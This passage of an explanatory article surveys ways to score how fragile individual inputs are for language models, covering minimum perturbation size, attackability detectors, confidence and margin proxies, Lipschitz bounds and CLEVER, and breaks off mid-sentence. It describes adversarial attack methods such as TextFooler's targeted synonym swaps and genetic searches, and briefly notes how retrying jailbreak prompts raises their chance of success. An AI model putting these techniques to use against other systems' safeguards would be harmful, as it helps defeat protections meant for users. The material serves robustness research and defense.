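# Ranking individual inputs by how easily small changes upset a language model, and using the ranking in attacks and robust training

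## Robustness of a model and robustness of a single input

The robustness of a language model is how stable its output remains when its input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a misspelt word, a stray space or a synonym. Researchers usually measure it over a whole dataset by editing every text, running the model again and reporting how far accuracy falls. Local robustness is the model's stability around a single input. It can vary between inputs, and a model that handles one sentence steadily may change its answer to another after a trivial edit. A fragility score measures how easily small changes to an input alter the model's output, so researchers can use it to sort a dataset from the most fragile texts to the least.

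Larger and newer models still have the problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other harmless edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most damaging word-level edit, accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The open models in the same test, some of them far smaller, lost between 7.1 and 9.4. These are net figures for whole benchmarks. On a hundred questions, a six-point drop could mean that six answers went from right to wrong, or that twenty did while fourteen others went from wrong to right.

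### From text to embedding to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A small network then transforms each vector separately. The base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of the older work in this field attacks, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

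Each layer of the model outputs one vector per token, called a hidden state. A text's embedding is a single vector that combines these hidden states. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes it as a weighted sum, with weights derived from the model's attention outputs. It does this at the first layer, where the vectors are still close to the input words, and at the last, where they are close to the model's answer.

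The steps after the last layer depend on the model's task. A model that labels texts turns the final embedding into a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, write such a model in two stages, F(x) = C(h), where x is the text, h its embedding and C the classifying stage. A model that generates text uses the final vector at the last position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. Because the choice of token is often partly random, a change in output is harder to define for generated text than for a label.

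### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a typo, a synonym or a slight shift in its embedding. An adversarial example is a perturbed input that changes the model's answer while staying close to the original. People usually find these examples by searching for them. Raina and Gales state the two conditions as F(x) ≠ F(x′) and G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x′ is the altered text, G measures the distance between two texts, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as small.

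*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for such attacks, gives an example. A BERT sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "Perfect" was changed to "Spotless", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

The swap came from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It ranks the words in an input by how much the model's confidence changes when each one is deleted. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure, and stops once the predicted label changes. On short film reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. When the researchers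 picked the same number of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from targeting the influential words.

This kind of search is difficult with text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives two reasons: text is discrete, and the altered version has to respect the meaning. An attacker can darken a pixel very slightly, but can't change the word "perfect" by a similarly tiny amount.

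Researchers disagree about how often attacks preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues asked human judges to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, examined individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Both findings can be true, since a review may stay positive overall even when one of its words is replaced by a word with a different meaning. Still, the second finding is a reason for caution about any fragility score that relies on such attacks, because if an edit changes what a text means, the model's changed answer may be correct.

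### What an average leaves out

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which it has the intended effect. For classifiers, they also call this the fooling rate and count only inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

If two classifiers each have a failure rate of 40% on the same 100 reviews, they may fail on the same 40 reviews or on entirely different ones. For example, one may fail on reviews 1 to 40 and the other on reviews 61 to 100. If each has a failure rate of 80%, at least 60 reviews must be failures for both.

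Measurements by Raina and Gales show the same pattern for four attacks on one model, rather than one attack on several models. TextFooler fooled their BERT sentiment classifier on 80.7% of inputs, an attack based on a genetic algorithm on 80.6%, and the other two attacks on 78.2% and 63.9%. At least one of the four succeeded on 96.1% of inputs. So 15.4% of inputs withstood TextFooler but fell to another attack, and a list of safe inputs based on TextFooler alone would have wrongly included all of them.

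A success rate also doesn't measure how reliably each input fails. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. They ran 100 harmful prompts many times through Llama 2 chat models while varying the temperature, a setting for the randomness of sampling. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts changed considerably. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while more went from practically zero to a small positive chance. Such a small increase matters if an attacker can retry, because a prompt whose chance rises from zero to 1% will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

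Romanou and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let Y be 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, over all questions and all edited versions of each question. Its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, which is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. V_prompt is the average variance among versions of the same question. Suppose two models both answer 80% of all versions correctly. One gets 80% of the questions right in every version and the rest wrong in every version, while the other gets each question right in 80% of its versions. Total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both, but it is all V_item for the first model and all V_prompt for the second. In the real models tested, V_prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more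 than a quarter in the commercial ones. Each version ran only once, so part of V_prompt's share may come from randomness in the models' answers.

### Three choices behind every fragility score

Scoring the robustness of a single input requires choosing how to measure changes in the input and in the output, and whether to report the worst case or an average over many changes. Scores that differ in any of these choices can rank the same inputs differently.

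The simplest way to measure a change to an input is to count the edited characters or words. This takes little compute, but it treats changing "good" to "food" as a tiny edit despite the difference in meaning. The common alternative embeds both texts with a separate sentence-embedding model and takes one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so paraphrases come out close together. A researcher can also measure distance in the embeddings of the model under study, but a point near the original may not correspond to any text a person could type.

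On the output side, a score can record whether the label flipped, how far the probabilities moved, or how far the last hidden states moved. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a comparison of six kinds of text corruption in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, notes that a small change in output may hide a substantial shift in the hidden states. Such an input counts as robust on one measure and fragile on another.

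The choice between worst case and average is easiest to see in an example from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. Around input A, a classifier labels 99% of nearby points correctly; around input B, only 1%. A worst-case test asks whether any nearby point produces an error, finds one in both cases and declares A and B equally non-robust. The average-case measure is the probability that the label survives random noise e:

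p(x) = P[F(x + e) = F(x)]

The worst-case test shows only whether p(x) is below one. That may be the right test against an adversary who has plenty of time to search. But for ordinary users who make random typos, A is nearly safe, while B is very unreliable.

Averaging over noisy copies of an input can be slow. Han and colleagues found that plain sampling needs around 10,000 copies per input to converge, even for small image classifiers, so they derived a faster analytical estimate. They also use Gaussian noise, which suits pixels. For text, researchers must choose which edits to sample and how often, and the average depends on that choice.

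Existing scores combine these choices in different ways. Some measure the smallest change that alters the answer, while others compare distances between inputs with distances between the corresponding outputs.

### What a method needs to read from the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets someone choose inputs and see outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of the interior, such as embeddings or neuron activations, and white-box access covers everything, including weights and gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each number inside the model, or in the input's embedding, changes. An attacker who has it can use it to choose which changes to make, without trial and error. Each level includes the ones before it. For example, *From Transparency to Accountability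 and Back* (2024) observes that anyone who holds the weights can always compute the output probabilities from them.

Sources differ on whether an attack that reads a model's confidence scores is black-box or grey-box. NIST counts such attacks as black-box, and TextFooler, which needs those scores, is also called black-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to log-probabilities as grey-box. For a fragility score, the practical question is whether it needs outputs alone (with or without probabilities), hidden states, or gradients.

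Cheng and colleagues correctly describe their score as working "without modifying internal parameters", but that only rules out retraining. A method that leaves every weight unchanged may still read hidden states or gradients, which requires users to run the model on their own machine or persuade the developer to provide a special interface. The score in *SALMAN* needs hidden states from the first and last layers, so nobody can compute it directly for a model that returns only text. Needing no access to the weights is a stronger condition than leaving them unchanged, because a method can read weights without changing them.

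The gap matters in practice because, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have only black-box access. Evaluators can compute the ranking on an open proxy model and hope that it also holds for the closed one.

### Adversarial training and the two uses of a ranking

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to mislead it, together with their correct labels. In Morris and colleagues' version, the model first trains on clean text. An attack then produces an adversarial version of every input, these versions replace the originals, and the software periodically makes new ones as the model's weak points change. They tried it on a small LSTM, an older type of network, with 3,000 film-review sentences. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, while accuracy on clean text dropped from 77.3% to 61.9%. NIST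 says that such a loss is usual and that generating adversarial examples throughout training takes a lot of computation.

Ranking inputs is useful largely because it saves computation. An attacker or tester with a limited budget can start with the inputs most likely to fail. Someone training a model can select the fragile examples or give them more weight. Cheng and colleagues use their score for both attacks and training.

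## The smallest change that alters the answer

The most direct fragility score for an input is its minimum perturbation size, the size of the smallest change that makes the model answer differently. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) defined this score for image classifiers and then extended it to text.

### Images and texts

An image is a list of pixel values, so an attacker can perturb it by adding another list of numbers, δ. For an image x and a model F, the minimum perturbation size is

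δ̂(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where the model switches from one label to another, so δ̂ is the distance from the image to the nearest part of that boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give an equivalent definition, the largest radius around the input within which no perturbation changes the label.

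Raina and Gales estimated δ̂ with a simple attack called FGSM, which uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases it. Their estimate was the smallest ε that changed the label. They called an image attackable if the estimate was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39.

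This procedure doesn't carry over to text, where edits are discrete. They also can't be invisible, because a reader can always tell two different texts apart, as *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that language models are very sensitive to tokenization. A one-letter typo can split a word into different tokens, so the model starts from different vectors.

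Raina and Gales therefore define the size of a text perturbation in two steps. The rules of a particular attack first fix a set A of altered texts that the attack may use. Typical rules allow only synonyms of the same part of speech and protect very common words such as "the". A distance G then measures how far each altered text lies from the original in meaning. A common choice is the cosine distance

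G(x, x′) = 1 − h·h′

where h and h′ are the two texts' sentence embeddings, scaled to length one. The minimum perturbation size of text n for model k is then

δ̂ₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ = min { G(xₙ, x′) : x′ ∈ A and Fₖ(x′) ≠ Fₖ(xₙ) }

In words, take every allowed rewrite that changes the model's answer and report the distance of the closest one.

Suppose an attack allows three rewrites of a review, at distances 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 from the original, and the last two change the label. The minimum perturbation size is 0.12. If the attack's rules had excluded the rewrite at 0.12, the minimum would have been 0.30 for the same review and model. The minimum also depends on the embedding model used to measure distance, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a different one gives different distances and therefore a different estimate of robustness.

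To sort texts into groups, Raina and Gales plotted the share of film reviews that the TextFooler attack could flip as they relaxed the limit on distance, and used the curve to choose two thresholds. A text is attackable if its minimum perturbation size is below 0.15, robust if it is above 0.35, and neither if it falls in between. They wanted this gap because the attacks' default limits often allow unnatural sentences, so a single cut-off at the default would have counted many texts as attackable because of rewrites that no one would write. TextFooler requires each rewrite to stay within two limits, one on the distance between whole sentences and one on the distance between each word and its replacement.

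These labels hold for one model. A text is universally attackable for a set of models M if it is attackable on every one of them:

Aₙ⁽ᴹ⁾ = ⋂ Aₙ,ₖ over all models k in M

Adding a model to the set can only shrink the group of texts that qualify. Universal robustness has the same form.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

Computing the exact minimum is impractical for large networks, even for images. Ngnawé and colleagues report that exact verification methods are practical only up to about 100,000 activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. BERT-base exceeds that on a single short text, since 50 tokens produce 50 × 768 × 12 = 460,800 numbers in the hidden states alone.

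For text, the set A is finite but too large to try every rewrite. If ten words in a review have 50 possible synonyms each, and each word can also stay as it is, there are 51¹⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁷. Attacks search a tiny part of this set. To get a minimum perturbation size rather than just success or failure, the researcher has to repeat the search under different distance limits, for every text and every model.

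A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the model's answer. If it finds a label-changing rewrite at distance 0.2, the true minimum is 0.2 or less, because the search may have missed a closer one. If the attack finds nothing, the true minimum could still be anything. The label "attackable" is therefore more reliable than the label "robust". One successful rewrite at 0.10 proves that a text is attackable under the attack's own rules, but a text may be labelled "robust" only because the search stopped too early.

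A stronger search can change the classifier's answer on many texts that withstand a weaker one. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares two existing attacks, A2T and BAE, with a new one based on a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising rewrites. The accuracy of a small convolutional classifier fell from 76.8% to 44.3% under A2T, 27.6% under BAE and 5.8% under the genetic attack, which queried the model about six times as often as A2T. So at least 38% of the texts withstood A2T but not the genetic attack. Some of these would have stayed robust under a tight distance limit, because the genetic attack changed more of the words (21%, against 14% for A2T).

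Some evidence suggests that good attacks on images come close to the true minimum. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated δ̂ with an attack built to find the nearest boundary point. They then compared the share of images whose estimates exceeded a standard distance with the share that survived a strong suite of other attacks at that distance. The two shares differed by about one percentage point or less on average. There is less reason to trust such estimates for text, because different attacks give very different results for which inputs are easiest to flip.

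### A detector that replaces the search

Raina and Gales wanted to identify attackable texts without the search, for a model they could not attack. They used a small classifier, the attackability detector, which takes a text's embedding and estimates the probability that the text is attackable.

They worked with two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Twitter Emotions contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions. On each dataset they fine-tuned four transformers of about 110 million weights: BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The detector could learn from the first three, and ELECTRA was the unseen target.

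The first step takes the most computation. They ran TextFooler on every validation text (872 reviews and 2,000 tweets) against each of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and recorded the minimum perturbation sizes. They then compared each size with the 0.15 threshold to give every text a yes-or-no label for each model.

They then trained one detector per model. Its input is the model's final-layer embedding h, a vector of 768 numbers, and its output is

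p(attackable) = σ(W₁ σ(W₀ h))

W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights learned in training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The single hidden layer has 768 units, giving about 590,000 weights, roughly half a percent of BERT's size.

Scoring a new text takes one pass through each of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Each detector returns a probability, and the score is based on the average of the three. Because fewer texts are attackable on all models than on any one of them, Raina and Gales lower the average by raising it to a power α. The power is positive, so it doesn't change how texts rank. The computation doesn't use ELECTRA or run an attack on the new text.

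For comparison, they ranked the same texts by model confidence, the probability of the predicted label, and treated the least confident ones as attackable. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are attackable) and recall (the share of attackable texts that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the best F1 over all cut-offs on the unseen test texts, with TextFooler as the attack in both training and testing. The confidence columns use ELECTRA's own confidence, so this baseline, unlike the detector, had access to the target model.

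| Texts that count as attackable | SST-2, confidence | SST-2, detector | Twitter, confidence | Twitter, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on ELECTRA | 0.244 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Attackable on all four models | 0.103 | 0.281 | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA but not on all of the other three | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.236 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA alone | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.055 |

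The detector's clearest advantage is on texts that are attackable on all four models, which it is designed to find. In Raina and Gales's figures, confidence does better than the detector in the third row on SST-2 and the fourth on Twitter, although they write that the detector performs best in every setting. The detector has no information about weaknesses specific to ELECTRA, and no method does well on texts that only ELECTRA gets wrong.

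The absolute scores are modest. An F1 of 0.461 means that at least one of precision and recall was no higher than 46.1%. F1 also depends on how common attackable texts are. If 12% of reviews were attackable, a method that flagged every review would have a precision of 0.12, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.21. On such a dataset, the 0.244 for confidence would be barely better than no ranking, while 0.461 would be a real improvement. For the same reason, scores in different rows are not comparable.

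Results for robust texts were weaker. On SST-2 the detector scored 0.476, against 0.448 for ELECTRA's confidence. On Twitter it scored 0.220, more than double the baseline's 0.099 but still low. The labels may partly explain this, since a text counts as robust when TextFooler fails to find a close rewrite, and TextFooler can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Confidence and entropy as stand-ins

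The idea of using a model's uncertainty as a fragility score came from research on adversarial training. Zeng and colleagues (2020) used confidence to decide how much weight each adversarial example should have, and Kim and colleagues (2021) used entropy to pick out vulnerable inputs. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the labels:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Confidence and entropy take little compute, because one ordinary run of the model gives all the probabilities. With two labels, as in SST-2, confidence, entropy and the margin between the top two labels all rank texts identically. With more labels, the rankings can differ. Suppose a model gives one tweet probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two emotions and zero for the other four, and gives a second tweet 0.5 for one emotion and 0.1 for each of the other five. Confidence is 0.5 for both. Entropy is 0.69 for the first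 and 1.50 for the second, so the second looks more fragile by entropy. The first looks more fragile by margin, because its top two labels are exactly tied, while the second has a margin of 0.4.

The larger problem is that all of these quantities describe the output, while the minimum perturbation size is a distance between inputs. The relationship between them depends on how fast the output changes as the input changes. Suppose the top label leads by 2 points on one text and by 6 on another, and each unit of input change reduces the lead by 1 point on the first text and 10 on the second. The first answer flips after 2 units of change and the second after 0.6, even though the second started with three times the lead. The "Spotless" swap, which overturned a 99% confident answer from BERT, is an example.

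For text, the minimum perturbation size also depends on which rewrites the attack allows, and the model's confidence doesn't reflect this. A review that the model classifies with low confidence may contain no word with a close enough synonym, so TextFooler will fail on it. A detector trained on attack results can learn such patterns from the texts themselves. That would help explain why a detector built from BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa could be better than ELECTRA's own confidence for identifying ELECTRA's fragile inputs.

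Margins do offer a guarantee, but only in one direction. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) contains a short proof. Let g be the lead of the top label's raw score (its logit) over the runner-up's, and suppose that no label's score can move by more than ε. At worst the winner loses ε and a rival gains ε, so the lead is still at least g − 2ε, and the answer cannot change if g > 2ε. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives the bound in another form. If a perturbation flips the label and Δ is the list of changes in all the scores, then

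g ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂

So the answer flips only if the margin is small compared with how far the scores move. An input with a small margin may still be stable, because its scores may hardly move. *FragileFlow* (2026) calls right answers with a small margin "correct-but-fragile", but by this reasoning some of them will not be fragile.

The margin works much better for ordinary typing errors than it did against TextFooler. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed apostrophes and accents from French multiple-choice questions or added keyboard typos, then tested six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on them. For each model, they sorted the questions it had first answered correctly into four equal groups by margin. The group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the answers that went from right to wrong, depending on the model and the number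 of edits. If margins were irrelevant, it would contain about 25%.

Their counts also show that the guarantee is one-way. A large margin was a good sign of safety, but most low-margin questions kept their correct answers too. Under the heavier edits, Qwen3-8B lost 115 correct answers, 99 of them in the lowest-margin group. That group contains about 620 questions, so about 16% of them flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest.

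The result probably differs from TextFooler's because the edits are chosen differently. Random typos mostly change the scores only a little, so they tend to flip an answer only when the top scores are nearly tied. TextFooler searches for the words that change the scores most and can flip an answer even when its score is well ahead. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

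Training also affects how well the margin tracks minimum perturbation size. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained image classifiers. They call a model margin-consistent if sorting inputs by margin gives the same order as sorting them by minimum perturbation size. They prove that the margin can perfectly separate robust from non-robust inputs at every threshold if and only if the model is margin-consistent. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. In 30 of the models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margin ordered at least 84% of pairs correctly. In the other two, τ was 0.28 and 0.43, which correspond to 64% and about 72% of pairs.

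For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues used a method similar to the attackability detector. They estimated minimum perturbation sizes for 5,000 training images and trained a small network to predict them from the model's embeddings. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The embeddings evidently contained information about distance to the boundary that was missing from the margin.

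Most classifiers have had no adversarial training, and for them it is harder to predict how well confidence will identify the inputs that are easily upset. Raina and Gales tested ordinary models in their image experiments. The target's own confidence did slightly better than the detector on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object (F1 of 0.693 against 0.683), and slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred (0.845 against 0.874). Their text results support their conclusion that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy more strongly than these image results do.

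### Predicting fragile inputs for newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend these questions to models that generate text. A label flip is no longer the natural sign of fragility, so the studies define fragility in different ways. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the definition closest to minimum perturbation size, but applies it inside the model. It measures how far the final hidden state can shift before the next-token probabilities change by an unacceptable amount.

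At that last stage the geometry is simple. Each possible answer i has a weight vector wᵢ, and its score fᵢ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. As Ngnawé and colleagues set out for classifiers, the distance from the hidden state to the boundary between answers i and j is

d = (fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

which is the margin divided by how different the two weight vectors are. The same formula applies to the top two tokens of a language model, and it takes almost no computation. What it leaves open is which edits to the text would push the hidden state that far, and answering that brings back the search through all the earlier layers.

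Other researchers train probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states much as the attackability detector does. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer when asked to reconsider. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) make the most careful comparison with uncertainty in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, changing only a detail irrelevant to the answer, and used algebra software to prove that the answer stayed the same. In one kinetic energy problem, the laboratory's floor area rises from 10 to 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer of 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds.

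Mishra and colleagues count a problem as sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer drops by at least 0.5 between the original and any other version, so the probability falls by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They use the largest drop over three fixed edits and don't search for the smallest edit. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 32, and only 25 problems were sensitive for both models.

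They then tried to predict which problems were sensitive for Qwen before it produced any answer. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive problem scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe on the hidden state at layer 18 of 28, averaged over the four versions, reached 0.760. A probe given only one version, as is realistic in practice, reached 0.747. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, passed through a classifier trained on the same labels, reached 0.727. The difference between 0.760 and 0.727 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so 135 problems were too few to show that the hidden states predicted sensitivity better than entropy did. A language model that judged the problems directly scored 0.480.

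Uncertainty performs much better here than on SST-2. This fits the results on French typos, where the edits were also fixed in advance rather than chosen to do the most damage to a particular model. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a similar finding by the developers of the PromptSensiScore measure, that a model's confidence while generating correlates with how stable its responses are across equivalent prompts.

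A probe trained to detect sensitivity may also be detecting difficulty. Mishra and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, and it identified the sensitive problems with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly higher than the sensitivity probe's. Most of the signal remained (0.738) after they removed the part that the correctness probe could explain, so sensitivity and difficulty overlap but are not the same. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) does not separate the two, because its task is to predict whether the model answers a given version of a question correctly. If the model gets the original question and all nine variations wrong, the question is difficult but perfectly stable.

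Easy questions can be fragile as well. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered accuracy most for Mistral-7B on the easier half of a science quiz called ARC, by ten percentage points. On the harder half, both models tested lost six or seven points. The difference may be partly because a model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them.

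## How fast the output changes near an input

Scores based on the margin or on confidence leave out the slope, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves.

### Slope at a point and slope in a region

The local Lipschitz constant around an input is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a small region around it. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, define it for a ball B centred on the input x₀:

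L(x₀) = sup ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ over all x₁ ≠ x₂ in B

Here f turns an input into a list of output numbers, ‖·‖ is straight-line distance, and sup is the largest value the ratio reaches or approaches. For a language model, x is usually the token vectors that enter the first layer, because text is discrete.

The Jacobian of a model at x is a table with one row per output number and one column per input number. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that input. The Jacobian norm is the table's largest singular value, and it gives the most that the model magnifies any tiny change at x. For a smooth function, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the ball around x, so the norm at x can be smaller than the constant but never larger. For example, the function x² has slope 2 at x = 1, but its slope reaches 3 within 0.5 of that point.

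The norm takes little computation. A text of 50 tokens enters BERT-base as 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers. For an output of two label scores, the Jacobian has two rows, and each takes one backward pass through the network. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, the Jacobian has more than 29 million entries, but the power method finds the norm without computing them all. It starts from a random direction, multiplies it repeatedly by the Jacobian and its transpose, and converges to the direction that the model magnifies most. Yudin and colleagues used this method to compute a norm for every image in a test set.

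The exact local constant is much harder to compute. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. They instead compute guaranteed upper bounds for plain feedforward networks without attention. As the ball shrinks, these bounds approach the Jacobian norm at its centre.

A global Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a model's output can change across all possible inputs. Standard attention has no such constant, because its slope grows without limit as the input vectors grow. Even if one existed, a single number for the whole model couldn't rank individual inputs.

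### A safe distance from the margin and the slope

Let g(x) be the lead of the model's answer over a rival label, and let L be the local Lipschitz constant of g in a ball of radius R around x₀. A change δ that stays inside the ball can reduce the lead by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖

The rival cannot overtake while the right-hand side is positive, which means while ‖δ‖ < g(x₀)/L. Taking the most dangerous rival gives a lower bound on the minimum perturbation size:

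δ̂(x₀) ≥ min { gⱼ(x₀)/Lⱼ over all rivals j, R }

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof, with a picture. Near x₀, the graph of g lies inside a double cone whose sides have slopes L and −L, so the lead can't reach zero before the lower side of the cone does.

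The safe distance is capped at R because L applies only within the ball of radius R where it was measured. A larger ball raises the cap but may include points where the output changes faster, which would raise L and shorten the safe distance.

This formula uses the slope of the margin. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the safe distance shrinks to g/(√2 L) if only the slope L of the whole list of scores is available. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it can change up to √2 times as fast as the list.

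Take three inputs to a classifier with two labels, and suppose the ball has a radius of at least 1.

| Input | Margin | Slope of the margin | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

From most to least fragile, the inputs rank C, A, B by slope and A, C, B by safe distance. By confidence they rank B, A, C, which is also the order by margin because there are only two labels. Someone who could attack only one input would therefore pick a different one under each score.

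Even the third ranking may be wrong, because a safe distance is only a lower bound. The steepest slope near A may point away from the decision boundary, and then A's answer might stay the same under changes of size 3. But if an attack flips A's answer at distance 0.7, A's minimum perturbation size lies between 0.5 and 0.7. B and C are safe up to 1 and 0.8, so A must be the most fragile of the three.

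### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues turned the bound into CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score for large image classifiers. The margin can be read directly from the classifier's output, so only L has to be estimated.

For a given image and rival label, the method picks 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, computes the gradient of the margin at each and keeps the largest gradient norm. It does this 500 times. Even the largest of these 500 maxima is probably too low, because random points rarely hit the steepest spot. To correct for this, the method fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. According to extreme value theory, this is one of only three families of distribution that the maxima of large samples can follow, and it has a finite upper end. The method takes that upper end as L and divides the margin by it.

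A true lower bound can never exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds, so Weng and colleagues counted the images whose CLEVER score exceeded that distance. With straight-line distance and the stronger of two attacks, this happened for at most 4% of images on two ImageNet classifiers, but for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. The average score was often well below the average attack distance. For ResNet-50 with a random target label, for example, the score averaged 0.299 and the attack distance 0.647. These checks concern the size of the scores. A ranking also requires that the images with the lowest scores be the ones for which the smallest changes fool the classifier.

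Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. In it, a step added in front of a fragile network rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network works about as well as before and is just as easy to fool. But its output is flat between steps, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Ordinary rounding in computer arithmetic can have the same effect, and users can't tell from the score that this has happened.

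Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* with a version that replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This works if the user knows the step is there. Luo and colleagues' review still classes CLEVER as an estimate without a formal certificate.

Computation is another obstacle. Each score takes 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 gradients per rival label, so ranking the 872 validation reviews of SST-2 would take about 446 million gradients.

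### The slope of attention

Transformers raise the question of which inputs make attention steep. Earlier bounds on the slope of an attention block used only the sizes of its weights and inputs. Yudin and colleagues added the attention pattern itself, which differs from input to input. For one attention head, they prove

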